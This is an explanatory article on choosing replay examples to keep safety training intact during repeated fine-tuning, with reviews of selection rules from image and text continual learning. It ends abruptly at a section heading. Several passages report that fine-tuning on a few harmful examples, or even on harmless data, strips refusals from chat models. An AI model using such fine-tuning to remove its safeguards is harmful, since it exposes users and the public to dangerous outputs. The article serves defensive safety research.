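# Choosing replay examples to preserve safety training when language models are repeatedly fine-tuned

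## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and what a replay buffer does

Replay is a way of training a neural network on new data without losing what it learned earlier. It mixes some of the earlier training examples in with the new ones. Researchers now use it on chatbots, where new training can weaken behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. The set of kept examples is usually small, a few hundred out of many thousands, so replay requires a way to choose them.

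### Training, and training again

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't make it reliably refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. For safety training, they then pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until these responses become probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, people or other models rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

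Fine-tuning is further training of this sort on a smaller dataset, often a customer's own. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a request, $y$ is the desired response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce $y$ and grows as $y$ becomes less probable.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in $W$.

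Continual fine-tuning means training an already trained model on a succession of new datasets. Some companies do this with their own models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which sells a code editor, describes a loop that uses users' reactions to train the company's coding model and can release a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new training. OpenAI describes that training as starting from a base model, though, so its updates may not build on one another as Cursor's do.

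Customers also fine-tune models repeatedly. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains how to fine-tune an OpenAI model that has already been fine-tuned, and Google Cloud offers the same for its Gemini models, partly so that customers can keep a model up to date with new data. OpenAI, however, has closed its own self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will stop taking new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still fine-tune it as often as they like.

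### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the safety problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two models with extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after fine-tuning. There were 30 instructions for each of 11 categories, which the team drew from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that got a 5.

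Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. More worrying for ordinary users, the rate also rose when no sabotage was intended. The team fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and (for Llama only) on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images. One pass through the data raised the rate every time.

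| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues guessed that the original safety data might have covered some categories better than others, or that the difference came from the pre-training text, but they did not settle which.

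Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) later found the same thing with other data in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on an ordinary task. The model answered 66.0% of harmful test requests unsafely after fine-tuning on maths problems, 46.4% after Python code, and 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

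The size of the loss varies a lot with the data and the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and cut unsafe responses from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the batch size, with little change in usefulness. Another harmless dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage, with 0.0% unsafe responses after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. Kim and colleagues judged safety by looking for stock refusal phrases, a cruder test than a judge model, and their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, but the drop within their own experiment is large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning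 set-up changed safety scores by surprising amounts. A gap of a few points between two replay buffers may therefore come from chance variation between training runs.

### Forgetting and replay

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may weaken refusals because of a tension between being helpful and being harmless, or because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learned behaviour when it trains on new data.

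Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Fine-tuning on maths problems changes those weights to make the maths answers more probable. The loss doesn't measure refusals, so it doesn't penalise a change that helps slightly with maths but breaks a refusal. LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting, because the matrices it adds alter the same outputs.

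There are rival accounts of how fine-tuning weakens refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism on the output side of the model, and that this explains why refusals are both so fragile and recoverable. Replay looks like a sensible remedy on either account because it puts refusals back into the training loss.

The trainer keeps a limited set of earlier examples, called a replay buffer, and trains the model on them together with the new data. Some researchers call this rehearsal. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Model builders also use replay in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing the new data with part of a base model's original training data and examples that the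 base model generated.

Jupiter-N's makers could do this because the developers of their base model, Nemotron 3 Super, had published its post-training data. For many models the original safety examples are private, so people fill the buffer from a public collection such as WildJailbreak, a large set of harmful and harmless requests with suitable responses. Researchers also call this replay, although it is strictly a substitute because the model may never have been trained on those examples.

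### One training step

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) shuffles a buffer of 500 safety examples into 5,000 examples of a new task, so one example in eleven comes from the buffer. If the model trains on batches of 22 examples and updates its weights after each batch, an average batch holds 20 new examples, perhaps fragments of Python to complete, and two from the buffer. One of the two might be a request for a forged invoice, paired with a refusal, and the other a question about spotting forged invoices, paired with a proper answer.

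The model processes all 22 requests and computes, for each token in each target response, how probable that token currently is. The training program averages the cross-entropy over the new examples, takes a separate average over the buffer examples, multiplies the second by a weight $\beta$ and adds the two:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big)$$

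Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $X$ and $Y$ are the new requests and responses, and $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are those from the buffer. The program then moves each weight it is training slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. When a change would make the Python more probable and the refusal less probable, the two terms push the weight in opposite directions, so the change is smaller or even reversed.

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set $\beta = 1$ for plain replay. Because each group is averaged separately, the two buffer examples together then count about as much as the twenty new ones, so each buffer example has roughly ten times the influence of a new one. It is also reused on every pass through the data. (By chance, about one batch in eight would contain no buffer examples.) A buffer of 500 therefore has more influence than its size suggests, and the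 choice of those 500 could plausibly matter. Their full loss also has a third term, taken from a method called Dark Experience Replay, which keeps the model's raw token scores near those of the model before fine-tuning.

### Counting failures in both directions

The usual measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge model:

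$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful test requests}}$$

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from work on deliberate attacks, but researchers use it even when the fine-tuning data is harmless and there is no attack. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado test on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, so 12 harmful answers would give an ASR of 5%. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a similar but stricter measure, since it counts only the responses with the worst score.

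The over-refusal rate is the corresponding figure for harmless requests:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{harmless test requests}}$$

Testers usually pick harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because an overcautious model wrongly refuses these.

A model that responds to every message with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of 0%, the best possible score, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that complies with every request has a perfect over-refusal rate of 0% and an ASR close to 100%. Real models can get fairly near this second extreme. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths data in which one example in ten was harmful, its over-refusal rate was 1.3%, which looks excellent on its own, but its ASR reached 76.7%.

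Replay can also make a model refuse too often, because a buffer containing only refusals rewards refusing regardless of the request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer has 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. Choosing the harmless examples is as much a part of the selection problem as choosing the harmful ones. Studies generally also report the score on the new task, because a model could keep all its refusals by learning nothing new.

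### Which examples to keep

Someone has to choose which safety examples go into a replay buffer that holds only a few hundred. Alssum and colleagues kept 250 or 500 from a pool of 10,000, leaving out at least 95%.

Random sampling gives every candidate the same chance of entering the buffer. Class-balanced selection takes equal numbers from each harm category, however common each is in the pool. Diversity-aware selection picks examples that differ from one another, often by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. Choosing examples whose embeddings are far apart avoids filling the buffer with many versions of the same phishing request.

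The results of Qi and colleagues are mixed evidence on whether the choice of replay examples matters. Harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in some categories more than others. If refusals about fraud are among the first to go, a buffer with many fraud examples should work better than one that happens to contain two. However, ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests of nearly every kind, including ones quite unlike the ten. This suggests that refusal is largely one shared behaviour. If so, a handful of almost any refusals might preserve it, and careful selection would help very little.

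Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca mixed with different numbers of safety examples. The model's harmfulness rate was 31.8% with none, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 did not lower the rate, and even the lowest rate was far above the original model's 5.5%.

The choice of loss is also separate from the choice of examples. With the same examples in the buffer, a trainer can have the model reproduce the written refusals or match its own earlier token scores, and can set $\beta$ high or low. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fix the 500 examples and vary the loss. A test of selection must instead change only which examples are in the buffer, keeping their number, the loss, $\beta$ and the training settings the same. It also needs several random buffers for comparison, since any one random draw may be a lucky one.

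## Selection rules from image classification

The main rules for choosing replay examples come from research on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. In a typical experiment, a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on, and is then tested on all ten digits. Without replay, it fails almost completely. In *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, Chrysakis and Moens (2020) taught a network the digits one after another with no replay buffer, and it scored 10.1%, about what guessing would give.

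In many of these experiments, examples arrive in a stream, a few at a time, and any example not added to the buffer on arrival is lost. Someone building a safety buffer usually has the whole pool on disk and can look through it before choosing. Rules designed for streams also work on a stored pool, though some of their odder features exist because of the streaming setup.

### Reservoir sampling

Suppose a buffer has room for $M$ examples, and nobody knows how many will arrive. Reservoir sampling still gives every example the same chance of ending up in the buffer. Vitter's *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), which had records on magnetic tape in mind, credits the basic version to Alan Waterman. It has three steps:

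1. Store the first $M$ examples.
2. When the $n$th example arrives, keep it with probability $M/n$ and otherwise discard it.
3. To make room for an example that gets in, overwrite a stored one picked at random.

To see why this is fair, suppose that each of the first $n-1$ examples has a chance $M/(n-1)$ of being in the buffer. The $n$th example gets in with probability $M/n$. A stored example loses its place only if the newcomer gets in (probability $M/n$) and lands on that example's slot (probability $1/M$). The chance of both is $1/n$, so the stored example survives with probability $(n-1)/n$, and its overall chance of being in the buffer is now

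$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{M}{n}$$

which is the same as the newcomer's. The argument repeats for every later arrival.

With a buffer of 100 and a stream of 10,000, the 101st example enters the buffer with probability 99% and the last one with probability 1%. Early examples are more likely to enter, but thousands of later examples could then replace them. By Vitter's formula, about 560 of the 10,000 enter the buffer, and later arrivals overwrite about 460 of those.

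Reservoir sampling needs only a counter and a random number generator, not labels, embeddings or gradients. If the pool is on disk, drawing 100 examples at random is equivalent.

Some replay buffers that researchers call "random" are not uniform samples of the stream, though. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compares its method with a baseline that adds each new batch to the buffer, then discards examples at random until the buffer is back to its fixed size. An old example faces the same risk of being discarded at every batch, however long the stream has run, so old examples disappear. In a test on five successive pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the final buffer of 1,000 held 849 examples from the last pair, 127 from the fourth, and 24 from the first three combined,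 so a method can beat this baseline just by keeping more old data.

### A pool with a rare class

A weakness of uniform sampling is that it stores few examples of rare classes. If a pool of 10,000 examples has 9,000 from class A, 900 from class B and 100 from class C, a random buffer of 100 holds, on average, 90 examples of A, 9 of B and 1 of C. The arithmetic is the same whether the classes are digits or types of harmful request.

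Random buffers contain an average of 1 example from class C, but the number varies a lot between buffers. The first draw misses class C with probability 9,900/10,000, the second with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. The product of all 100 probabilities is 0.364, so more than a third of random buffers contain nothing from class C. Another 37% contain exactly one example, so a trainer who draws one random buffer has roughly a three-in-four chance of getting at most one.

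Reservoir sampling reproduces the distribution of the data in its buffer, so if the data is imbalanced, the buffer is too. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) describes this as the method's Achilles heel.

Whether that is a problem depends on the data the model is used on afterwards. If class C also makes up 1% of the test data, forgetting it entirely lowers accuracy by one percentage point. If the three classes are equally common in the test data, forgetting C lowers accuracy by 33 points. Standard image test sets have roughly equal numbers per class, so when a network is trained on lopsided data and tested on one of these sets, balancing the replay examples across classes greatly improves its score.

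### Class-balanced reservoir sampling

Chrysakis and Moens changed reservoir sampling so that it evens out the classes as the stream goes by. Their rule, class-balanced reservoir sampling, needs the label of every example but no advance knowledge of how many classes there are or how common each will be. It calls a class "full" once that class has, at any time, been the largest in the buffer (or joint largest). The procedure is as follows:

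1. Store everything until the buffer has no free slots.
2. If a new example belongs to a class that isn't full, store it, and overwrite a random example from the largest class.
3. If its class $c$ is full, store it with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of examples of $c$ now in the buffer and $n_c$ is the number that have arrived so far. It overwrites a random stored example of the same class.

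Step 2 evens out the number of stored examples per class. Step 3 is ordinary reservoir sampling within one class, so the stored examples of each class are still a random sample of that class.

Suppose all of class A in the three-class pool arrives first. Class A fills all 100 slots and becomes full, and from then on new A examples can only replace old ones. Then B arrives, and its first 50 examples each replace an A, which leaves 50 of each and makes B full too. The examples of C then replace examples from whichever class is largest, and the buffer ends up with about 33 of each class. It has kept 33% of class C but only 0.4% of class A. If C had contained only 20 examples, the buffer would have kept all 20 and split the other 80 slots between A and B. The rule never discards an example from a class that is smaller than an equal share of the buffer.

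Chrysakis and Moens tested the rule on streams in which the most common class could be 100 times as frequent as the rarest. They used four image datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Balanced selection beat reservoir sampling on all four, by 83.3% to 67.9% on MNIST and by 40.2% to 28.1% on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten streams. They also varied the buffer size on Fashion-MNIST.

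| Buffer size | Reservoir sampling | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.7% | 66.5% |
| 500 | 64.3% | 75.8% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 77.1% |

The advantage is large for small buffers and nearly gone at 5,000.

A simpler fix for a lopsided buffer would be to keep its contents and replay the rare classes more often. Chrysakis and Moens tried this on the digits with a buffer of 1,000. Reweighting raised the accuracy of reservoir sampling from 71.3% to 76.3%, still far below the 86.0% that balanced selection reached without it. So most of the gain from balanced selection seems to come from storing more distinct examples of the rare classes.

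They also acknowledge that equal shares assume all classes are equally hard and equally important to learn. With better information about the classes, one could set unequal shares. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2022) tested seven unequal schemes on the digits, favouring earlier, later or middle tasks. With 100 stored examples, equal shares per task gave 82.4% accuracy, and the unequal schemes gave between 72.8% and 81.0%. None of those schemes used information about which tasks were hard, so the result doesn't rule out that a better-informed split could beat equal shares.

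### Herding

Once each class has its share of the buffer, a selection rule determines which of its examples to keep. Class-balanced reservoir sampling picks them at random. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) uses herding, which picks a set of examples whose average is close to the average of the whole class.

Herding works on feature vectors. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before it assigns a label, and it serves as an embedding of the image. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$, and $\mu$ for the average over all images of the class. Herding chooses the examples $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ one at a time, and the $k$th choice is

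$$p_k=\arg\min_{x}\left\|\mu-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\right\|$$

In words, it adds whichever image brings the average of the chosen set closest to the class average.

Suppose each image has a single feature, and five images have the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, which average 4. Herding selects the 4 first. It then selects the 5, because the resulting average of 4.5 is closer to 4 than any other remaining image would give. Next it selects the 2, which brings the average to 3.67, and then the 8. The selection starts in the middle of the class and works outwards, with later choices offsetting the error in the average left by earlier ones.

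The order matters because each class's share of the memory shrinks as new classes are added. With room for $K$ examples and $t$ classes so far, iCaRL keeps $K/t$ examples per class. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, $K$ was 2,000, so each class had 200 slots after the first ten classes and 20 after all hundred. To reduce the number of examples for a class, iCaRL drops them from the end of its list. It can't recompute the class average because the original data is gone by then, but the first 20 examples chosen already approximate that average well.

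iCaRL learned CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time, with an average accuracy of 64.1% over the successive tests. A comparable method without stored examples managed 44.4%. That is good evidence for keeping examples but says little about herding, because the comparison changes several things at once. iCaRL uses its stored images to classify new ones, by finding the class whose stored average is nearest, and it also uses distillation, training the updated network to reproduce its own earlier outputs. Accurate class averages are worth more to such a method than to one that only replays.

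Later results are mixed. Merlin and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 iCaRL did as well with 200 stored examples as random replay did with 800, but on CORe50-NC, a benchmark built for continual learning, random replay was better at every buffer size. These comparisons again test iCaRL as a whole rather than herding alone. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (Javed and Shafait, 2018) tested herding alone and found that random choice within each class did just as well. This is probably because the features shift with each round of training, so a set chosen to match the old average may not match the new one.

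### Gradient-based sample selection

Herding looks for typical examples. Aljundi and colleagues arrived at nearly the opposite advice by asking what a stored example is for. Ideally, learning something new would never make the network worse at anything it had already learned. For a new example $(x_t, y_t)$, they write this as

$$\min_\theta\ \ell\big(f(x_t;\theta),y_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)\le \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta^{t-1}),y_i\big)\ \text{ for every earlier } i$$

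where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta^{t-1}$ stands for the weights before the update. The update should lower the loss on the new example as far as possible without raising the loss on any earlier one.

The next step is to express the constraints as gradients. The gradient $g_i$ of example $i$ is the direction in weight space along which the loss on that example rises fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the update is a small step of size $\eta$ along $-g$, the loss on example $i$ changes by about $-\eta\langle g, g_i\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The loss doesn't rise as long as

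$$\langle g,g_i\rangle\ge 0$$

that is, as long as $g$ and $g_i$ are no more than 90° apart.

Each earlier example therefore rules out half of all update directions, and the updates that satisfy every constraint form a cone. A buffer of $M$ examples imposes only $M$ constraints, so the allowed region is larger and includes updates that worsen performance on some of the discarded examples. The best buffer keeps this region as small as possible, which brings it closest to the region that the full data would allow.

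In two dimensions, if two gradients are $\alpha$ degrees apart, the directions allowed by both fill a wedge of $180-\alpha$ degrees. Gradients 10° apart leave a wedge of 170°, so storing the second example adds almost nothing. Gradients 120° apart leave only 60°. Given three candidates whose gradients point at 0°, 10° and 120°, and room for two, one should keep those at 0° and 120° because they leave the narrowest wedge.

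With thousands of dimensions, the size of the cone (its solid angle) is too hard to compute. Aljundi and colleagues replace it with the sum of the cosines between all pairs of stored gradients. If $u_i$ is the gradient $g_i$ rescaled to length 1, the cosine between two gradients is the dot product of their rescaled versions, and the best buffer $B$ of $M$ examples is the one that gives

$$\min_{|B|=M}\ \sum_{i\in B}\sum_{j\in B} u_i\cdot u_j$$ A cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, so a small sum means widely spread gradients. The variance of the gradient directions in the buffer equals $1$ minus this sum divided by $M^2$. Minimising the sum is thus the same as maximising the variance, and in this sense choosing good constraints amounts to choosing diverse examples. The step from solid angle to cosines rests on a simulation and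 not on a proof. For random vectors in 200 dimensions, the two measures rose and fell together.

Finding the best buffer exactly requires integer quadratic programming, which becomes slow for large buffers. The team's greedy version needs much less computation. It scores each example by taking the highest cosine similarity between its gradient and those of ten random examples in the buffer, then adding 1 to keep the score positive. A high score means the buffer already holds a similar example.

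Once the buffer is full, the greedy version rejects any new example with a score of 1 or more, so an example can be added only if its gradient points away from all ten. The method then picks a stored example as a candidate for removal, with probability proportional to its score $C_i$. The new example, with score $c$, replaces it with probability $C_i/(C_i+c)$. If the stored example has a score of 1.6 and the new one has a score of 0.8, the probability of replacement is two thirds.

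(The constraints serve only to choose the examples. For training, the team mostly used ordinary replay, because enforcing the constraints at every step is expensive. Enforcing them did help in a small test, with 76.3% accuracy against 71.3% for a buffer of 100 digits.)

With digits arriving in five pairs and a buffer of 300 examples, the greedy version reached 82.6% accuracy, the exact version 75.9%, and the "random" baseline 37.5%. That baseline loses its old examples, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. For a more informative comparison with true reservoir sampling, the team made five streams in which one pair of digits had 2,000 examples and the other pairs had 200 each, and again stored 300. Reservoir sampling averaged 69.1%, the exact version 76.5%, and the greedy version 78.0%, with three runs per stream.

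These streams were imbalanced, which is where reservoir sampling does worst. When Chrysakis and Moens used even more imbalanced streams, the greedy gradient method still beat reservoir sampling on the digits, 74.2% to 67.9%, but lost to it on CIFAR-100, 23.0% to 28.1%. It also did worse than class-balanced sampling on all four datasets. Gradient-based selection left rare digits nearly as scarce in the buffer as reservoir sampling did, even though it isn't designed to match the stream's proportions.

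It is also unclear whether gradients are the best way to measure diversity. Aljundi and colleagues also tried clustering examples by their features and storing the cluster centres. With 300 digits stored, this scored 75.8%, level with the exact gradient method. On CIFAR-10, the greedy gradient method scored 33.6% against 26.7% for feature clustering, though both scores are low.

### Balance across labels and diversity within them

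The failure on rare digits shows that balance and diversity are separate properties, and a buffer can easily have one without the other.

Suppose that the 9,000 examples of class A in the three-class pool are handwritten sevens, and that 1% of them have a bar through the stem. A buffer balanced by label has room for 33 sevens. If it picks them at random, there is a 72% chance that none has a bar. *D-CBRS* (2022) makes this criticism of class-balanced reservoir sampling, which implicitly treats every example of a class as equally informative. Its method adds a measure of diversity within the class.

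Conversely, a rule that selects only for variety might fill most of its slots with sevens, which vary in slant, thickness and size, and keep only one or two examples from a small, uniform class.

Balanced sampling requires labels. A collection of digits already includes them, but for harmful requests somebody has to draw up a list of categories and sort every example into it, and a different list would produce a different "balanced" buffer. Once the labels exist, balancing adds almost no computing time. Chrysakis and Moens measured 19 milliseconds per batch for balanced sampling on the digits, about the same as for reservoir sampling.

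Choosing a diverse set requires a way to measure how much examples differ, but not category labels. An embedding takes one forward pass through a network per example. Clustering, a greedy rule, or a determinantal point process (a random procedure that favours spread-out sets) can then pick the examples. Gradients take more computation and memory, because each example also needs a backward pass and the resulting vector has one number for every weight. The greedy gradient method took 296 milliseconds per batch on the digits. On the CIFAR collections, where the network has about 11 million weights, the ten gradients it held for comparison took up 36 times as much memory as the stored images.

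One full gradient for a language model with seven billion weights would take up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Using only the gradients of the small LoRA matrices greatly reduces the storage needed. Unlike labels, embeddings and gradients also go out of date as the network trains.

### Why diversity favours outliers and errors

A rule that favors examples unlike the others will pick the strangest ones in the pool. Some of these are useful, such as a handwritten seven with a bar through it. Others are smudges, pictures of the wrong thing, or mislabeled pictures, and a distance measure doesn't separate these from rare but valid examples.

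A rule that selects examples for diverse gradients is especially prone to picking mislabeled ones. Consider a network that computes a single probability $p$ that a picture shows a seven. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one picture is $(p-y)$ times the gradient of the network's raw score, where $y$ is 1 if the label is "seven" and 0 if not. For a picture of a seven, this factor is negative ($p-1$) if the label is right and positive ($p$) if it is wrong. The same picture therefore gives opposite gradients under the two labels, with a cosine of −1, which is as diverse as two gradients can be by that measure.

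The constraints also work poorly here. One copy of the picture rules out any update that makes "seven" less probable, and the other rules out any update that makes it more probable, so only updates that leave its probability unchanged are allowed. Aljundi and colleagues mention this case but assume that the data has no such outliers.

If 100 of the 10,000 examples in a pool have wrong labels, a random buffer of 100 will contain one of them on average, while a rule that selects examples with unusual gradients could include dozens. In a safety buffer, the equivalent of a wrong label is a harmful request paired with a helpful answer, and the trainer would replay it on every pass through the data.

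Balanced selection has a milder form of the problem because it keeps every example of a very small class, including the bad ones. Herding is more resistant, at least at first, because a strange example usually pulls the average of the selected examples away from the class average, so herding tends to select it late.

### Combining the rules

Recent methods aim for both balance and diversity while keeping typical examples. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two buffers. A fast buffer takes in recent examples by reservoir sampling, while a slow buffer holds a more careful selection from every task so far. Training replays examples from both.

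To choose examples for the slow buffer, the method scores a candidate set $S$ from the task's data $X$ in two ways. The first is an entropy, which measures diversity:

$$H_2(S)=-\log\Big(\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 when two examples are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart, so a set of near-duplicates has low entropy and a spread-out set has high entropy. The other score is the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence $D_{CS}(X,S)$, which is zero when the set has the same distribution as the full data and grows as the two come apart. The method looks for the set that minimises

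$$-H_2(S)+\lambda\,D_{CS}(X,S)$$

with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 in the experiments. A buffer made up of outliers would do well on entropy, but its divergence would be high, so the divergence term works against the problem with smudges and wrong labels.

When a task ends and the slow buffer has to make room, the method balances the classes by giving each an equal share of the slots. Within each class, it finds the most central example and removes those closest to it as redundant, so the more unusual ones stay. (The paper's formula for "cosine distance" is cosine similarity, which would reverse the selection, but the text makes the intention clear.) This trimming step has no divergence term, so an outlier that got into the slow buffer will probably survive it.

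In tests on simulated data, Wu and colleagues found that the method seldom chose a more diverse set than random sampling did, unless they set $\lambda$ to zero and stopped favoring typical examples altogether. Random samples are already fairly diverse, so a selection rule has less room to improve on them than one might expect.

Their accuracy results fit with that. They built the system on DER++, a replay method that normally uses a single reservoir-sampled buffer. On a sequence of 20 tasks made by scrambling the pixels of digits in different ways, the new system scored 85.0% against the original's 83.6% with 200 stored examples, 88.6% against 88.2% with 500, and 89.0% against 90.2% with 1,000. The small gain becomes a loss as storage grows. The system did better on CIFAR-10, but the settings listed there for a "memory size" of 200 give each of its two buffers 200 slots, so it may have had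 twice the storage of the methods it was compared with.

Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test, keeping both buffers but filling them by reservoir sampling, with all other settings unchanged. Careful selection was clearly better with 200 examples, but with 1,000 it made little difference on two of the three datasets. It also took a lot of computation, since each change of task required many rounds of optimisation.

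On Fashion-MNIST, too, the advantage of balanced sampling shrank from 12.8 points with 100 stored examples to 1.9 with 5,000. The three-class pool suggests that this happens because larger random buffers are less likely to leave out rare classes. In that pool, a random buffer of 100 contains no examples of the rare class more than a third of the time, while a random buffer of 1,000 contains about ten on average and has none in only about one of 40,000 draws.

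## Random and selective buffers in text classification and question answering

Careful selection has helped less with text than with images. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) compared seven ways of filling a replay buffer, and none clearly beat random sampling.

The team used BERT, an early language model that turns text into vectors, and added a small layer to produce the answer. For text classification, they trained it on five datasets in turn (news articles, encyclopedia entries, Yahoo questions, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews), with 575,000 training examples in 33 classes overall. The model trained on each new example only once. For question answering, the model had to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. It trained on four datasets of 60,000 to 90,000 examples each. The buffer could hold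 10% of the training data. The team tested each rule on four task orders, with five runs per order.

| Rule | What it stores | Text classification (accuracy) | Question answering (F1, word overlap with the right answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | A uniform random sample of the stream | 71.0% | 58.0 |
| Naive random | A fixed percentage of each task, at random | 70.3% | 57.8 |
| Minimum margin | Examples where the right class and its closest rival are nearly tied | 69.7% | 57.7 |
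| Ring buffer | The latest examples of each class, in equal numbers | 69.5% | 58.4 |
| Maximum loss | Batches with a high loss | 63.7% | 56.0 |
| Mean of features | Examples close to their class average | 61.6% | 56.6 |
| Surprise | Examples that make the model much less certain than the previous batch did | 60.9% | 58.0 |

The top four rules for text classification are too close to rank. On one task order, reservoir sampling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across the five runs, far more than the 1.5 points between first and fourth place. The bottom three rules are 7 to 10 points behind reservoir sampling, which is harder to attribute to chance. The differences are smaller in question answering. The ring buffer, which held an equal number of examples from each task because there are no classes, came first by less than half a point.

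The three weak rules left unbalanced buffers. Maximum loss and surprise favour examples unfamiliar to the model, usually those from the newest task, so they overwrote examples from the early tasks and the model forgot those tasks. Mean of features instead kept examples close to those already in the buffer, and Araujo and colleagues suspect that the BERT vector it used is a poor measure of similarity. All three rules improved with more memory, and all seven performed about equally well when the buffer had room for 50% to 70% of the data.

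Lopsided buffers don't explain all of the forgetting, though. In one task order, selecting examples by maximum loss or by surprise stored plenty of Yahoo questions, and the model still forgot much of that task. The team guesses that the stored questions were unrepresentative.

The experiment replayed a much smaller share of its buffer than safety replay does. The model replayed only one old example for every hundred new ones, or about 5,750 over the whole text classification run, from a buffer that grew to 57,500, so most stored examples were never replayed. In safety replay, the model trains on all 500 examples in the buffer on every pass, so the choice of examples could do more good or harm.

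### Why random samples do well

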